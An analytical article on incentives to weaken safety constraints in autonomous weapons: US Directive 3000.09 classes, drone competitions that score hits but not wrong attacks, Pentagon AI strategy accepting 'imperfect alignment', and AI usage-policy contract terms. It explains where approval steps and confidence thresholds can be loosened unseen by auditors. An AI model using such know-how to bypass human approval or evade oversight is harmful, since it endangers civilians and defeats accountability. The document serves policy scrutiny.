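# Commercial and military pressure to weaken safety constraints in autonomous weapons

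## What a safety constraint in an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. Warships carry the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that an operator can switch to automatic when too many missiles arrive at once. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the office that last rewrote US policy on the subject, says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Newer software lets weapons recognize more kinds of targets. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it, can now carry an image classifier trained on one army's tanks.

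A safety constraint is any limit on what a weapon may attack and under what conditions, whether set by hardware, software, contract or orders. It may confine the weapon to one valley, to ships, or to attacks that an officer has approved. Several parties have reasons to loosen such limits, some of them good. Buyers want a weapon that still works when the enemy jams its radio, suppliers want to win the contract, and commanders want to finish the mission without losing their own people.

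The US vocabulary for safety constraints in autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced in 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't set a fixed amount of control or prohibit any class of weapon. In 2026 the White House ordered the department to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so the 2023 wording may change.

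The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War. The Trump administration made the change, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, and new memoranda use the new name. Older documents keep the old name, including the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, which is now hosted on war.gov. Both names, and "the Pentagon", refer to the same body.

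### From finding a target to attacking it

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from searching for a target to striking it. Sensors first acquire an object, meaning they pick it out from its surroundings, and software then tracks and identifies it. The system may cue the object to an operator by marking it on a screen. If there are several targets, a person or the system ranks them. The last steps are timing the shot and guiding the weapon over the final stretch to the target.

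Target selection falls somewhere in that sequence. The Department of Defense defines it as the identification of a target, or of a specific group of targets, for engagement, the military word for an attack. Selecting a tank therefore means deciding that it is to be attacked, which goes beyond recognizing it as a tank. Software can correctly identify a tank without establishing whose it is, whether the crew is surrendering or who is standing beside it.

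The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) describes a 2023 demonstration by Anduril, a US defence company, in which a soldier and software divided the work. The soldier sent out a pair of drones, one with sensors and one with a warhead, to search for signals of interest. The search led to the positive identification of a surface-to-air missile site. After the initial tasking, the soldier's only two acts were to designate the site as hostile and authorise the strike. While the armed drone attacked, the software sent the other drone to assess the damage.

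Constraints can apply at any of these steps. A boundary on the map limits where the weapon may search, a list of permitted objects limits what it may identify as a target, and a required approval limits which targets it may select. The Department of Defense also limits the attack as a whole. The weapon must complete it within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

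### The three US classes

A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may automate everything else, including tracking, identification and the final approach. The class includes many weapons that look independent in flight. Horowitz gave Schneider the example of a pilot who fires a missile at an enemy radar, believing it to be a legitimate target. After some distance the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody can supervise or control the missile after launch, and Horowitz pointed out that the radar might be on the roof of a school. Directive 3000.09 still counts such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on, so the constraint in this case is a rule about when and where to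 fire.

An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy, which has targeted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies. The Russian V2U may also qualify, if Ukrainian intelligence is right that it can detect, select and attack targets without a radio link. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive's 2023 definition dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change has little effect because the directive defines an operator as a person.

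In the US scheme, an operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an attack. A familiar example is the Phalanx in automatic mode with a sailor at the console. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must act for an attack to happen, whereas the operator of a supervised one must act to prevent it. A distracted operator may therefore fail to launch an attack with a semi-autonomous weapon, but fail to stop one by a supervised weapon.

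The directive's glossary mostly settles how broad an operator's selection of targets can be, although a Just Security essay calls the directive unclear on this point. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon told to attack any T-72 it finds is autonomous however carefully someone chose the T-72. In a harder case from the same essay, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the swarm arrives. The glossary does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one under the original selection.

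### One drone, more than one class

Anduril's Altius drones show how hard it may be to tell from the hardware whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or operator-supervised. When Anduril introduced the armed versions in 2022, it claimed they were capable of "autonomous coordinated strike, target recognition and collaborative teaming" and said one operator could control several, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. Just Security concludes that the drone can run the whole mission cycle by itself, and notes that Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised weapon. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator makes the final call on each target. If so, the Altius is used as a semi-autonomous weapon.

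Anduril gave The War Zone a similar account, in which a human operator keeps the key decisions, including the order to strike an identified target, and onboard software flies the attack once the order is given. US Army trials in 2026 loosely fit this description. At an exercise in Morocco, programme staff launched the armed Altius-700M and handed it to soldiers for the terminal phase, an Army product manager told Janes. None of this is independent proof, because the accounts of how the approval works come from Anduril. A buyer would need to ask whether a customer could switch the approval step off or would need Anduril to rewrite the code, since the accounts leave this open. Just Security also warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, and the Altius has had both descriptions.

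The wording of Directive 3000.09 adds to the difficulty because its two main definitions use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and attack targets alone, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone with the full capability and a standing order to wait for approval fits both definitions. The directive's flow chart goes by intention, so a weapon "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system" needs no senior review under the directive. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside its approval. A unit that turned off the operator's approval step would therefore breach policy, but the drone's appearance would not change.

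In Libya, outsiders tried to work out a weapon's class after it had been used. A 2021 United Nations report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, being used there against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes, according to Just Security.

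### Where a constraint can sit

The strongest constraints are physical. A drone without the computer to run a recognition model cannot select targets by itself, and a weapon that depends on a model in a distant data centre loses access to it when the link fails. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, today's weapons often involve a human because of hardware limitations, but sometimes only because of a software choice. A manufacturer or military workshop has to open the weapon to change its hardware, and an inspector who opens it later can see the change, but people without access to the weapon have little evidence of what it contains.

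Physical limits can also be weaker than they look. OpenAI has argued that keeping its models in the cloud keeps them out of autonomous weapons. Horowitz has some sympathy for this distinction between cloud and onboard models, since a weapon that must work without a data link cannot depend on a model in the cloud. Anthropic, a rival AI company, rejects the distinction. Transformer gives a reason for doubting it, which is that on drones of a kind already flying in Ukraine, a small onboard model makes the split-second judgement about what is a target while the cloud does everything else. Keeping the large model in the cloud limits what that model can do in the last seconds, but not what the rest of the system does with its output.

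Onboard software holds most of the adjustable limits, including the permitted area, the score a target must reach, and the step that waits for approval. An approval step may be only a prompt. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a demonstration of Anduril's combat drone software in which an engineer set four drones moving with a few spoken words and the software responded with a synthesised request for authorisation. The supplier's programmers can remove a prompt like that, as can the military's own if they have the code. An operator can also remove it if a menu offers the option.

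The Department of Defense requires proof that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly, so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour soon after they discover it. The same capability lets them loosen a constraint just as quickly. As a safeguard, an instruction in force since September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and requires software teams to record which models and versions they used, MeriTalk reports. An auditor with access to those records could find a change, but a journalist or a foreign government could not.

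The AI model is a separate place where a safety constraint can sit, although it usually runs inside the onboard software. Training determines which objects the model recognises and how high it scores them. In a language model, training also shapes which requests it refuses. Anyone who can retrain the model can therefore change a limit without changing any setting. For example, if new training data make the model score farm lorries higher, more lorries will pass the same threshold. Even the buyer may miss such a change unless it repeats the old tests on the new version.

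Contracts bind the parties who sign them, but those parties can amend them. A supplier may write its own usage policy into the terms, or the buyer may insist on a clause that overrides it. Outsiders seldom see the full text. Transformer complains that without the whole of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, it is hard to establish what the humans "in the loop" will decide. The supplier may also have limited knowledge of how its system is used. One person with knowledge of the negotiations said that OpenAI's monitoring software could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a strike.

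Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when and how troops may use force. Higher command can change them in hours, and militaries usually keep them secret. Horowitz told Schneider that these rules, and the treaty obligations behind them, keep humans involved on the battlefield, and that Directive 3000.09 plays no part in this because it governs how weapons are developed and fielded. He overstates this a little, because the directive also requires commanders to use each weapon as approved. Schneider objected that orders and policies protect nobody if the people at the top disregard them. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason to do no business with the Pentagon at all, not an argument about autonomous weapons in particular. His reply is logically fair, but it offers little reassurance to a reviewer whose only constraint is an order.

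Legal constraints are the slowest to change and the easiest to monitor. Only a legislature can amend a statute, and only governments can agree to a treaty. Both normally act in public, although a government lawyer can reinterpret a statute or treaty in a secret memorandum. Directive 3000.09 is Defense Department policy rather than law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

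### An example drone

A hypothetical drone illustrates these differences. It is an anti-vehicle loitering munition with a camera, a recognition model and a radio link to one operator. Under its four constraints, it may attack a vehicle only if the vehicle's type is on a list, the vehicle is inside an area marked on the map, the model's score for it reaches a confidence threshold of 0.90, and the operator has approved that particular vehicle.

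| Constraint | Where it sits | Who can loosen it | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed vehicle types | AI model, plus a list in the onboard software | Whoever retrains the model or edits the list | Wrecks of a type never attacked before |
| Marked area | Mission file, loaded before launch | The mission planner | Strikes outside the area, if anyone has published its limits |
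| Confidence threshold | One number in the onboard software | A programmer, or the operator if a menu allows it | Almost nothing, short of a run of mistaken attacks |
| Operator approval | Onboard software and rules of engagement | A programmer by a setting, a commander by an order | Strikes that continue while the radio is jammed |

With all four constraints in place, the example drone is semi-autonomous. If a programmer removes only the approval step, it becomes autonomous, because a list of vehicle types is not a specific target group. Adding a stop button would then make it operator-supervised, which is still autonomous in the US scheme. If the programmer instead keeps the approval step but lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.60, the drone is still classed as semi-autonomous, even though the operator now sees many more doubtful vehicles and may approve some of them. The class depends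 on who selects the target, so a reviewer who checks only the class will miss changes to the other three constraints.

### What a constraint costs

The case for constraints is that they prevent what the Department of Defense calls unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The case against any particular constraint is that it can also lead to deaths. Suppose the example drone loses its radio link just as it finds a listed tank. The approval constraint forces it to break off, and the tank keeps firing at the infantry the drone was there to protect. Horowitz told Schneider that Russian jamming constantly cut the links to Ukrainian attack drones. Some Ukrainian weapons can now complete the last kilometre of an attack without an operator, against a library of permitted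 targets.

US policy openly accepts this trade-off. Under Directive 3000.09, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. In a September 2026 memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones, Secretary Pete Hegseth put more emphasis on the risk of delay, which he said commanders should weigh alongside the risk of using such a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he reissued the guidance in November as a "corrected copy". The department maintains that the memorandum speeds up approvals and does not change the rules on operational use.

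Horowitz argues that militaries have strong reasons to get the balance right, because soldiers' lives depend on weapons that work. The argument is convincing for a weapon that might attack its own side or miss the enemy, but weaker for one that reliably hits the enemy and occasionally hits a civilian lorry, because that error doesn't endanger the soldiers who depend on the weapon.

Whether loosening a constraint is justified therefore depends mostly on who does it and why. Suppose that trials show the example drone missing half of the real tanks at a threshold of 0.90, and finding most of them at 0.85 with hardly any more false identifications. An officer who has the authority to accept the added risk, and who lowers the threshold because of those results, has done the job properly. If a supplier's engineer makes the same change the night before a demonstration so that the drone will find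 something to hit, nobody has considered whether the added risk is acceptable.

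## Writing the requirement and running the competition

An engineer gains from lowering a threshold the night before a demonstration only if the demonstration rewards hits more than it punishes mistakes. The buyer decides that months earlier, when it writes the requirement, which defines what the weapon must do, and the competition rules, which define how it will score suppliers. If both cover range, speed and hits but leave out what the weapon must not attack, suppliers have a reason to weaken a safety constraint before anyone asks them to.

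### What the Drone Dominance Program rewards

The Pentagon is buying small one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode, through the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, which picks suppliers in four contests called Gauntlets. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027 and hopes to cut the unit price from $5,000 to about $3,000, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. An early notice to industry based the scoring mainly on two strikes with a 2 kg dummy payload, one at 10 km over open ground and one at 1 km in a mock town, DefenseScoop reported. At the first Gauntlet, in early 2026, evaluators scored strike accuracy, setup time and time to locate the target, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*.

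S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through a contracting channel for military prototypes, sets out the rules for the second contest. Long-range drones must strike at 5 to 20 km, and close-quarters drones must work inside buildings, trenches and tunnels. Both kinds must cope with jamming and hit several targets in quick succession. The performance score gives heavy weight to deployment speed, mission tempo, strike accuracy and how little attention the drone needs from its operator.

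In the long-range scenarios, operators must correctly identify enemy vehicles and command posts before attacking them. But the published criteria for the final event list no deduction for attacking the wrong target. There may still be one, since the department planned to publish the ranking but not the scoring method. The criteria also don't define "strike accuracy". If it means how close the drone lands to the point it aimed at, a drone that targets a farm lorry by mistake and hits it would count as accurate.

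The request also has safety requirements, but they protect the soldier who carries the drone and don't cover what it attacks. The drone must fly stably, its warhead needs a device that keeps it from going off before someone arms it, and live payloads need approval or a waiver from a joint weapon safety review.

A list of optional features that could set a supplier apart is more telling. It includes automatic target recognition, control of several drones by one operator, and onboard logic that lets the drone "continue its mission after the command link is severed". The second Gauntlet was to take place under continuous jamming and reward target recognition more heavily than the first, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*. The example drone from the previous section would score badly there because it breaks off if it loses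 contact before its operator has approved a vehicle, and its supplier would recognize that as the reason.

The supplier could meet the request with a semi-autonomous drone. The operator would approve a vehicle while the link still works, and the drone would then finish that one attack alone. A drone that keeps searching for a new target after the link fails would also meet the request, but it would be an autonomous weapon.

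### Deadlines and dependence on one buyer

The timetable leaves suppliers little time for unscored work. After a qualifying event in June 2026, the department planned to pick about ten suppliers for each mission. They would have to deliver 120 drones at least two weeks before the final, which was expected in late August. A supplier that missed the deadline would leave the contest and lose payment for the order. Winners would then have five months to fill orders of 4,000 to 8,000 drones.

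First place in the long-range category is worth 8,000 drones at $4,500 each, or $36 million before munitions. Fifth place is worth $18 million, and sixth would normally get nothing. A supplier that delivers late loses 20 per cent of its payment, which would come to $7.2 million if the whole first-place order were late. The request includes no comparable payment or penalty for keeping the drone off the wrong target. A firm with a spare week therefore has more financial reason to use it on the production line than on testing its recognition model against tractors and buses.

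The orders legally count as prototypes, although they cover tens of thousands of drones. Once a supplier completes an order, the department may award that supplier a production contract without further competition. If the prototype request leaves out a safety limit, there may be no later competition in which to add it, and the buyer would have to negotiate it with a supplier whose factory is already running.

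Suppliers also depend heavily on a single customer. In June 2026 Hegseth used the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) to put most unmanned programmes under one new office. The office covers smaller drones, ground robots, autonomy software and weapons that shoot down drones, but not existing programmes above a certain size. It steers the budgets, and the military services must buy as it directs. If a start-up that sells only to the US military falls out with this office, it can't easily sell its drone to another branch instead. National Law Review expects most of the purchasing money to stay with the services, which would reduce this dependence a little.

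The department counted 49 companies with 79 designs at the second qualifier. A supplier whose approval step customers cannot switch off must compete with suppliers that let customers decide. It may rank lower because of that step without ever hearing a complaint about it. This is an inference from the rules, not a documented case, and it applies more to a small firm with one product than to a large one that can withstand a loss.

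### The push for speed in the AI strategy

The push for speed extends well beyond drones. In November 2025 Hegseth reorganised weapons buying around "speed to capability" (Lehrer, Sopcisak and colleagues, 2025, *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform*). On 9 January 2026 he signed an AI strategy for the whole department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

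Hegseth does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a system does what its makers and users intend, and by that definition he is accepting systems that sometimes do something else. That may be sensible for a tool that summarises emails, but he sets no lower tolerance for Agent Network, a project in the same strategy to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

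The memo sets out procedures to put the slogan into practice. The department's AI office must report each month on how fast the leading projects deploy. It must also measure how much people use each AI system and how the system affects missions, and the department will decide which systems get more money mainly on the basis of those measurements. The memo lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate wherever they delay experiments and fielding. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. That wording is broad enough to cover Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, although Hegseth does not mention the directive and may not have had it in mind.

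He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. That leaves little time to repeat the tests that the previous version passed. The order is aimed at large general-purpose models, so it matters more for software that proposes targets to a headquarters than for the small classifier on a drone. In the same memo, he orders that contracts for AI services include an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the buyer use a product for any purpose the law permits.

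A second memo of the same date, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), announced that the department had replaced its requirements processes with a system that connects operational problems directly to resources. The old processes were notoriously slow, but they produced a document that a lawyer or a tester could object to before anyone spent money. A supplier can work from a problem such as "stop enemy armour at 15 km", but a reviewer would find very little in it to object to.

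This shifts the burden of explanation but doesn't remove a constraint from any weapon. A test officer who wants another month to check a recognition model may have to justify the delay to a board whose job is to remove delays. The strategy doesn't create a board for adding requirements that were forgotten.

The June memo goes further for drones by giving one office several jobs that can conflict. The office buys the systems, sets their safety certification standards, oversees their operational tests and decides when they are ready for mass production. Hegseth also gave it the power to halt the fielding of any system, and having a single official who cannot blame anyone else has some merit. But that official also reports to the deputy secretary every quarter on production milestones, so using the power would mean stopping a programme whose progress the official had been reporting.

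### Project Agincourt and combat as a test

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and a one-year effort called Project Agincourt to prepare for it. The project will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and choose which to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The project's leaders are Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which deals with commercial technology firms, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

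In an open letter in October, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," as quoted by MeriTalk. They promised that no system would be "declared ready on paper" and that commanders in each region could choose their own mix. Success will depend on how fast the military can find a working solution to a problem at the front that it can produce in quantity, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

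The same account highlights a line from the letter, "urgency does not excuse imprecision", which seems to refer to careful analysis of what to buy. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes the letter at greater length, and in the next sentence West and Strasiser promise to work analytically with the Joint Staff, the services and operational units. A reviewer should not read the line as a promise about targeting or a limit on any weapon.

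Combat is a demanding test of whether a drone works, but a poor test of whether it attacks the right targets. On a range, the staff place every vehicle and know which ones the drone should leave alone. Nobody at the front has that information. A burning lorry looks like a success on video whether it was carrying shells or food, and it will be counted as one unless somebody investigates. Misses are much easier to see. A programme that expands whatever does well in combat will therefore identify drones that miss much sooner than drones that hit civilians, which it may never identify. Strikes on friendly forces are an exception, because the unit that was hit will report them.

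The command does not exist yet and is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, under a November memo described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. National Law Review notes that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, and that a Senate committee's defence bill would set up a similar command with authority over operational testing. Support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. West and Strasiser wrote in the November memo that if no law is passed, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has. The new way of buying could therefore take effect without a vote in Congress.

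### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Hegseth draws on Ukraine for the idea. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as saying that the lesson from Ukraine is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Ukraine already rewards drone units for combat results. A unit uploads video of a strike, and officials check it and award points, which the unit spends on drones and other equipment in an online market.

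Ukrainian officials announced in 2025 that units earned 40 points for destroying a tank, 120 for capturing a soldier, and 6, later raised to 12, for killing one. The government revises the table as its priorities change, so these values may be out of date. Units earn nothing for a strike that the video doesn't confirm, but the officials announced no deduction for a confirmed strike on the wrong target. A unit that hits a decoy loses the drone, and a crew that kills a civilian may have to answer for it under military law, but neither mistake lowers the unit's points balance.

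Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange for its own, so it awards units ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one. A buyer that wants some kind of restraint can reward it. The points go to units, not manufacturers, but units choose what to order, so manufacturers have reason to build whatever earns points.

### A worked trial

Suppose a buyer sets out 100 enemy vehicles and 50 civilian or friendly ones on a range and tests two drones. Drone A makes 60 correct attacks and 1 wrong one. Drone B makes 80 correct attacks and 10 wrong ones. If the buyer scores only correct attacks, Drone B wins by 20.

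Now let each wrong attack cost *c* hits. A scores 60 − *c* and B scores 80 − 10*c*. A wins when

60 − *c* > 80 − 10*c*, which means 9*c* > 20, or *c* > 2.2 approximately.

With a penalty of 2 points per wrong attack, B still wins by 60 to 58. With a penalty of 3, A wins by 57 to 50. A buyer could include a deduction for wrong attacks in the rules and, if the penalty is too small, still choose the drone that makes ten times as many of them.

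A and B might be the same drone at two confidence thresholds. Going from A's setting to B's adds 20 correct attacks and 9 wrong ones, or about 2.2 hits for every extra mistake, which is the break-even penalty. If the penalty is lower than that, a supplier that wants the order should pick B's setting, even if no one at the company is reckless. With no penalty, it should keep lowering the threshold for as long as that adds hits.

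The right penalty depends on what the drone hit. Attacking a decoy wastes a drone and its munition, which together cost $7,750 at the long-range prices in the Drone Dominance request. But no one would seriously set the penalty for hitting a school bus at 2.2 tanks, or even 20. A drone can also make up for a penalty with enough correct hits. With a penalty of 3, a drone with 10 wrong attacks would need only 88 correct ones to beat A. A ceiling on attacks against protected vehicles prevents this. If the rules exclude any drone that attacks more than 2 of the 50, B is excluded no matter how many tanks it finds.

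Small trials make either rule unreliable. Each company brought 20 drones to the second Drone Dominance qualifier. If B made only 20 attacks, with the same one-in-nine chance of error each time, it would make no mistakes about one time in ten. And if the range held no civilian or friendly vehicles, B would have none to attack and would look strictly better than A.

### The case for buying fast and testing in the field

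Defenders of this way of buying have good arguments, and the first concerns delay. The Pentagon estimates that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A carefully limited drone that arrives three years late protects no one during those years. Infantry who lack it will call for artillery, whose shells can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, so the delay doesn't produce restraint either. Anyone who delays a weapon over its error rate ought to compare that rate with the error rate of whatever the troops are using instead.

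Soldiers also judge equipment harshly. Roughly 100 service members flew the drones at the first Gauntlet after two hours of training on each, and 11 of the 25 suppliers won orders, according to DroneXL (2026). The service members' opinions counted, and officials warned that a high-performance drone could score poorly if it was hard to operate, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. A drone that keeps identifying rocks as tanks wastes its operator's time and gives away the unit's position needlessly, so operators will rate it poorly even without a rule about wrong attacks. Horowitz's point that militaries want weapons that work applies best at close range, where the nearest wrong target is a member of the squad, and less well at 20 km.

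Field trials can also reveal faults that no document would. Suppliers at the second Gauntlet were not to know the scenarios fully in advance, so they couldn't tune a model to them, and soldiers rather than company pilots were to do the flying. The third contest is due to have unscripted scenarios and a standing test site where suppliers can fix problems in weeks. Under the old system, a contract could require correct identification for years before anyone tested the weapon against a muddy vehicle under a net.

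The department has also kept its safety checks. The Drone Dominance Program helps warhead makers through the weapon safety review but does not guarantee that they will pass. The documents for the third contest, listed on NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* page, include a software safety programme for weaponised drones and a guide to the data that suppliers must provide. This looks like progress, because the safety rules for the second contest covered software less. However, it is unclear from the titles whether the new documents cover target selection or only arming and flight.

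These arguments justify speed and testing in the field, but not leaving wrong attacks out of the score. Counting them would mean placing 50 old cars and lorries among the targets, which would add perhaps a day to a trial that has to run anyway.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

If soldiers and field trials weed out bad identification, winning drones should attack protected vehicles less often than losing ones. If competition rewards weak constraints, the winners should attack them as often or more often. The Pentagon could test this in its own Gauntlets by putting protected vehicles on the range and recording whether the drones attacked them. DroneXL reported that the department published the scoring method for the first contest. The department withheld the method for the second, which made the question harder for anyone else to check.

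An auditor could also compare each drone's confidence threshold at the qualifier, at the final and in the delivered batch. Suppliers may improve their drones between the qualifier and the final, and the Pentagon encourages them to, so a change alone does not prove competitive pressure. The clearest sign of it would be a threshold that drops just before a scored event with no trial results to explain the drop.

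Evidence from the new drone office's record will take longer to arrive. The office's defenders will have a strong case if it halts a drone for attacking the wrong targets and accepts the resulting delays in delivery, but not if every halt concerns batteries and supply chains.

### Reading a requirement

A reviewer of a draft requirement can ask how a supplier might deliver each thing it rewards by weakening a constraint. The answers for the example drone might look like this.

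| What the buyer rewards | The cheap way to deliver it | Wording that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed hits | Lower the confidence threshold | A ceiling on wrong attacks, on a range with a stated number of civilian and friendly vehicles |
| Time from launch to strike | Hurry the operator's approval | The clock stops while the operator checks the target |
| Working after the link fails | Let the drone choose a new target | The drone may finish an attack already approved, and otherwise breaks off |
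| Several drones per operator | Let one approval cover whatever the group finds | Each approval names a target, and testers count errors with all the drones in the air |
| Frequent software updates | Change the model after the trial | Each new version repeats the wrong-attack test before delivery |

The reviewer should also find out who can waive these requirements, and whether that person is also responsible for meeting the delivery date. Any waiver should be recorded in writing with the name of the person who granted it. The requirement should pair the limit on wrong attacks with a minimum number of hits, because otherwise a drone that never attacks would pass.

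## Agreeing the terms of use in the contract

A requirement sets out the buyer's limits on a weapon. Suppliers may also have limits, and AI companies publish theirs as usage policies, which state what customers may do with a product. A company that makes attack drones has little need for such a policy, but a company whose general-purpose model could end up choosing targets may care a great deal about having one. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 after the two failed to agree on whether a supplier can hold a military to such rules.

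### How a usage policy becomes binding

A company can rewrite its usage policy at will if the policy exists only on its website. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military use from its policy but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. By that summer each company had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The timing doesn't prove that they changed their rules to win the work, but the old rules would have been difficult to explain to a defence customer.

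A usage policy binds the buyer once a contract incorporates it. The contract should specify which version applies, because a buyer that accepts the policy "as amended" lets the supplier change the terms on its own. Who signs also matters. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a government version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through the platforms of other companies, which had agreed to a special usage policy, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

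Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions and couldn't see what the department typed into the model. Judge Rita Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". If a unit had broken the policy, Anthropic would have had to hear about it from somebody else. It could then have complained or sued, but most US government contracts require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending.

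A buyer can override a supplier's usage policy with a clause that permits any lawful use, but the contract needs to state that this clause prevails over the supplier's standard terms. Otherwise the contract may contain both the clause and a policy that contradicts it, and the parties' lawyers will dispute which governs.

### Three kinds of clause

A named prohibition, such as either of Anthropic's two, forbids a particular use whether or not the law allows it. A tied prohibition forbids a use only where some law or government policy already restricts it, so the reader has to look up that law or policy to find out what the clause forbids. An any-lawful-use clause forbids only what the law already forbids.

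Suppose an outside supplier provides the recognition model in the example drone, and the buyer makes the drone autonomous by removing the approval step. If the contract forbids use in autonomous weapons, the buyer has breached it. If the contract forbids only what Pentagon policy forbids, the buyer may use the model this way once senior officials have approved the weapon under Directive 3000.09. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the buyer has not breached the contract even if it skipped the senior review, because the directive is policy, not law.

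The clauses also respond differently when the rules around them change.

| What changes | Named prohibition | Tied to current law and policy | Tied to law and policy on the signing date | Any lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon relaxes Directive 3000.09 | Still applies in full | Relaxes too | The old text still applies | No effect, since the directive was never a limit |
| Congress bans a use | The statute applies as well | Tightens too | The statute applies as well | The buyer loses that use |
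| Government lawyers read a statute more loosely | Still applies in full | Relaxes, unless the supplier contests the reading | Open to dispute | Relaxes, unless the supplier contests the reading |
| The model becomes reliable enough for the use | Still applies until the parties amend it | No effect | No effect | No effect |

As the last row shows, the main drawback of a named prohibition is that it can outlive the reason for it. It can also be hard to define. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is not a term in Directive 3000.09, and the parties may disagree about whether it covers software that ranks targets for an officer who approves them in seconds. A ban on autonomous weapons does not protect any other constraint. The buyer of the example drone could keep the approval step, lower the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.60 and still comply with the ban.

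A prohibition tied to the government's own policy is easier for the government to accept because it adds little to the limits the government has already set for itself. But the supplier takes the risk that the government will change the policy. That risk became real in June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09.

### The 2025 agreements and the Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. The department did not object to Anthropic's limits at that point. Its counterintelligence agency had vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work with both prohibitions in place.

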